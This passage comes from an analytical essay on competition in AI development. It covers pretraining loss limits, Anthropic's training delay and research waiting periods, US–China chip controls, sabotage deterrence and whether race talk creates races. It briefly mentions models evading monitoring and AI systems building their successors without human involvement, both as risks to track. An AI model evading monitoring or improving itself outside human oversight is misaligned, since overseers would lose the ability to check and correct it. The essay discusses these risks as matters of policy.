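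Kaplan also thought that companies could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) illustrated this in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* with the absurd example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity.

Even honest figures are hard to compare, because companies differ in how they split text into tokens, the pieces that models read. Anthropic cuts each word into more tokens than OpenAI does, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two models have the same total loss on a file, 70 units. If one model reads the file as 100 tokens, its loss is 0.7 per token. If the other reads it as 140, its loss is 0.5 per token, so it looks much closer to the limit although it is no better. Larsen and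 colleagues think a third party could solve this fairly easily by testing every company's models on one shared set of data.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that if a limit covers only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models that behave in ways nobody intended. The 1922 naval treaty moved competition from battleships to cruisers in the same way. Kaplan wants to track several other things alongside the loss, including the finished model's ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

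A limit can also create risks later. If companies keep discovering better training methods that they aren't allowed to use, somebody may steal the methods, or a company that breaks the agreement may catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, because the benefit of the extra time may outweigh the harm from a later burst of faster progress.

### Six weeks, or two days

At the pace that OpenAI's models have kept since February 2026, six weeks of progress lowers the loss by about 0.018, which used to take about ten months. Anthropic's delay looks large by this measure, but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The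 delay applies to one training run while Anthropic's research continues, so the run can use whatever the researchers have learned by January.

In the same essay, Amodei also promised that Anthropic won't use a model that advances the frontier for research on improving future models until 14 days after training it. He hopes the law will eventually require 60 to 90 days. He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. The table gives two estimates of what such waiting periods would do if companies applied them from now on.

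| Waiting period | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks' delay to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks' to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days' delay to superintelligence |
| 60 days | – | 126 days' delay to superintelligence |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months' and 3.5–5 months' delay to the same two milestones | – |

The right-hand column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). That paper uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so the two sets of figures are not independent. The waits have a limited effect in that model because researchers keep working with the previous system, which is only slightly worse.

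A waiting period slows a process more as the process gets faster, as friction does in a machine. Bateson looked for this property in a restraint. If a company needs 180 days to produce each generation of models, a 14-day wait adds about 8 per cent to that time. If development speeds up until a generation takes 28 days, the same wait adds 50 per cent. Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running away.

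The statistician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days pitiful. He compares it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the only sensible thing to do is stop.

These estimates measure how well the delay works as a brake. As a costly signal of the kind Kydd studied, the delay should be judged by what Anthropic gives up, which may be a lot if customers move to a rival in the meantime. A step that is expensive for a company but barely affects the danger might still persuade a competitor to take a bigger one.

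### Do the companies react to each other?

Bateson's question about politicians also applies to AI companies. How far are they responding to their rivals, and how far to customers, investors and new technical possibilities? If OpenAI closed, Anthropic would feel less pressure, but its customers would still want better models and could turn to other competitors for them. Karpf blames a handful of companies racing "to win market share and attract investor cash", and notes that Anthropic had been telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market.

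In Richardson's equation dx/dt = ky − ax + g, the fatigue term (−ax) slows a country's arming because weapons cost money and bring none in. AI companies sell their systems, and a successful one raises money for the next, so the term can become positive. If it becomes +0.3x, spending doubles about every 2.3 years even when k is zero, meaning the company ignores its rivals. A chart of that growth would look the same as a chart of two companies driving each other on. The acceleration in OpenAI's loss is ambiguous in the same way, since a new technique or help from AI in research could have produced it without any rival.

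Anthropic's founding is better evidence of rivalry. According to Lawfare, Amodei left OpenAI because he feared that it did not take the dangers of AI seriously enough. This is fairly close to the religious schism to which Bateson compared symmetrical rivalry. It also shows how a restraint can fail, since the loss of employees who think a company reckless would be expected to slow it down, but Amodei and other departing employees founded a competitor.

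Amodei believes that competition can also push companies in a good direction, which he calls a Race to the Top. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always soon become much more interested in the practice. This is symmetrical rivalry over caution, and it would change Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model by making caution partly an advantage. He concedes that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, Anthropic induces others to race on both. He also considers Anthropic's own standard of safety woefully inadequate.

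Both accounts may be right, since the race between developers and the race between states could be speeding each other up. The test is whether safety practices spread faster than capabilities, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### Chips and the follower's reply

The United States and China are less evenly matched. Both want to be strong in AI, which makes them symmetrical rivals. But American companies design the best AI chips, which Chinese developers have depended on. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips and the machinery for making them. The American company Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers, and in October 2023 the department restricted those too.

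The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day of the Shenzhen summit. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it targets Chinese companies' remote use of restricted chips in data centres abroad. Those data centres now need a licence to supply Chinese companies with significant computing power.

China has mostly answered American restrictions in kind, whereas in a complementary relationship it would have accepted its dependence. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chips that Nvidia had designed to satisfy American rules, which helped Chinese chipmakers. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already trained a model close to the best American ones on about 2,000 of the slower Nvidia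 chips.

The timing in December 2024 is good evidence of a reaction. The discouragement of Nvidia's chips is more ambiguous, because China had long wanted its own chip industry.

Bateson's two stimulus terms give a simple model of such a pair. Suppose the leader, A, advances in proportion to its lead, and the follower, B, advances in proportion to how far behind it is. Both then add r(A − B) each year. With r = 0.3 and a lead of 10 units, each adds 3 units a year, the gap never closes, and neither side has a reason to stop. The growth is steady rather than accelerating, but it could continue for as long as both can pay for it.

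Chip controls also weaken a restraint on rivalry by cutting trade between rivals, as European nations were doing when Bateson wrote in 1935. Supporters can reply that selling chips helps a rival catch up, and that a longer lead leaves more room for care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formula supports that reply as long as enmity stays the same. If a lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 but the controls raise enmity from 0.4 to 0.6, the leader takes as much care as before.

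Amodei favours both export controls and negotiation. The commentator saanyaojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, summarises Amodei's earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* as treating AI as a source of national power and calling for a coalition of democracies to coordinate on chips and safety standards. In the November essay, Amodei rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and welcomes a hotline that Washington has set up with China for reporting AI incidents. Lifland thinks the United States should instead pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. Lifland would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

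Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about whether China is a fearful rival or an ambitious one. A fearful rival would probably respond to a pause with restraint, while an ambitious one would use the time to advance. They also disagree about how long it would take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland expects this to require a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead.

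### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to restrain the AI race without relying on trust between states. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's project before it produced an AI that could dominate it, perhaps by a cyberattack on a training run or, as a last resort, by bombing a data centre. Because every state can expect this, each has a reason not to attempt such a project. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the position of the great powers.

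In theory, the threat of sabotage should help restrain the race, since a state should expect more sabotage the closer it comes to dominance. Similarly, an Iatmul man who became too violent had to fear sorcery. But a state that fears sabotage can hide its data centres or move them underground, and its rival then has to guess what is inside. Such guesses can be badly wrong, as American planners' estimates of Soviet missiles were for years.

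Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected in 2025 that the threat doesn't resemble nuclear deterrence, because states can't see each other's progress well enough or be sure enough that sabotage would work. Under nuclear deterrence, states also threaten to retaliate for an attack that everyone would notice, whereas here they threaten to respond to research. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the idea later that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

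Judging by Lifland's estimate of the Anthropic delay, sabotage that delayed a rival's pretraining by six weeks but left its research running might put off dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Destroying the rival's computers would delay those capabilities for longer, but would also be much more likely to start a war.

### Whether talk of a race makes one

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could do harm even without a race, by discouraging cooperation and making haste seem necessary, and that it might also bring one about. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of an all-out Chinese drive for superintelligence. Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race, a term scholars usually reserve for unusually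 rapid growth in arms. He was more worried that armed forces would skimp on testing.

The United States and China have not used symmetrical language about AI. In July 2025 the White House published a plan for AI titled *Winning the Race*. Three days later China issued a plan for global governance of AI and proposed an international organisation for cooperation. Either government may have chosen its words for effect. China had announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, which sounds competitive.

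Bateson's loop of expectations explains how the word "race" could matter. Officials who expect a race restrict chips, the other side develops its own, and its progress then confirms their expectation. But the officials might have been right from the start. To tell the difference, a historian could look for decisions that one government justified by a rival's programme and check whether the programme existed. In the case of the American missile gap, the supposed Soviet lead did not exist. Nobody outside the Chinese government can yet properly check China's AI plans in this way, and how close Chinese companies are to American ones doesn't establish what the government is aiming at.

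### Sound response or self-made trap

The best case for racing is that if AI is going to decide which countries are rich and which can defend themselves, a state that stops alone takes a serious risk and gives up AI's benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so delay also harms people. Lawfare quotes Anthropic describing its own position as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for companies that care about safety to be at the frontier than to leave it to others.

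A company deciding alone can reasonably assume that AI development will continue regardless of what it does, because the others would probably carry on. But when every company reasons this way, their joint decisions make the assumption true. Altman, Musk, Amodei and more than a thousand employees have all expressed support for going slower, which suggests a stag hunt, in which each would hold back if it could rely on the rest to do the same. On this view, the companies are largely creating the race themselves, and inspections and a common limit could do a great deal to slow it.

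Such statements are easy to make, though, and some of the people making them may be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer to be the only one who speeds up. Karpf was suspicious because the call to slow down came from the company then in the lead, which a freeze would benefit. The delay, the September pause and the publication of internal figures are better evidence of sincerity because the companies gave something up. They don't yet show that an agreement would survive a rival's breakthrough. A company or country that faces a truly ambitious rival also can't escape the race by changing its own expectations. The account of the race as self-made is therefore more convincing for the American companies, which share a government that could bind them all, than for the two states.

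### Where the comparison with weapons fails

Competition over AI involves more parties than the Cold War, which had two main players. Several American companies compete with one another while the United States competes with China, whose companies also compete with one another. If one American company slows down, it may slightly ease the contest between the states but lose customers to an American competitor. The companies also depend on one another in ways that the superpowers never did. Google, for instance, owns part of Anthropic and rents it computing power while selling a rival model.

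Unlike warheads, AI systems are useful to ordinary people, so a halt to AI might, for example, delay a medical treatment. AI therefore has users and investors who would oppose restraint even if the companies trusted each other completely.

Unlike warheads, AI systems already help to build their successors, so part of the positive feedback occurs within each company and doesn't depend on a rival. A waiting period acts on this loop directly, but a treaty that ended the rivalry and still let AI improve AI would not.
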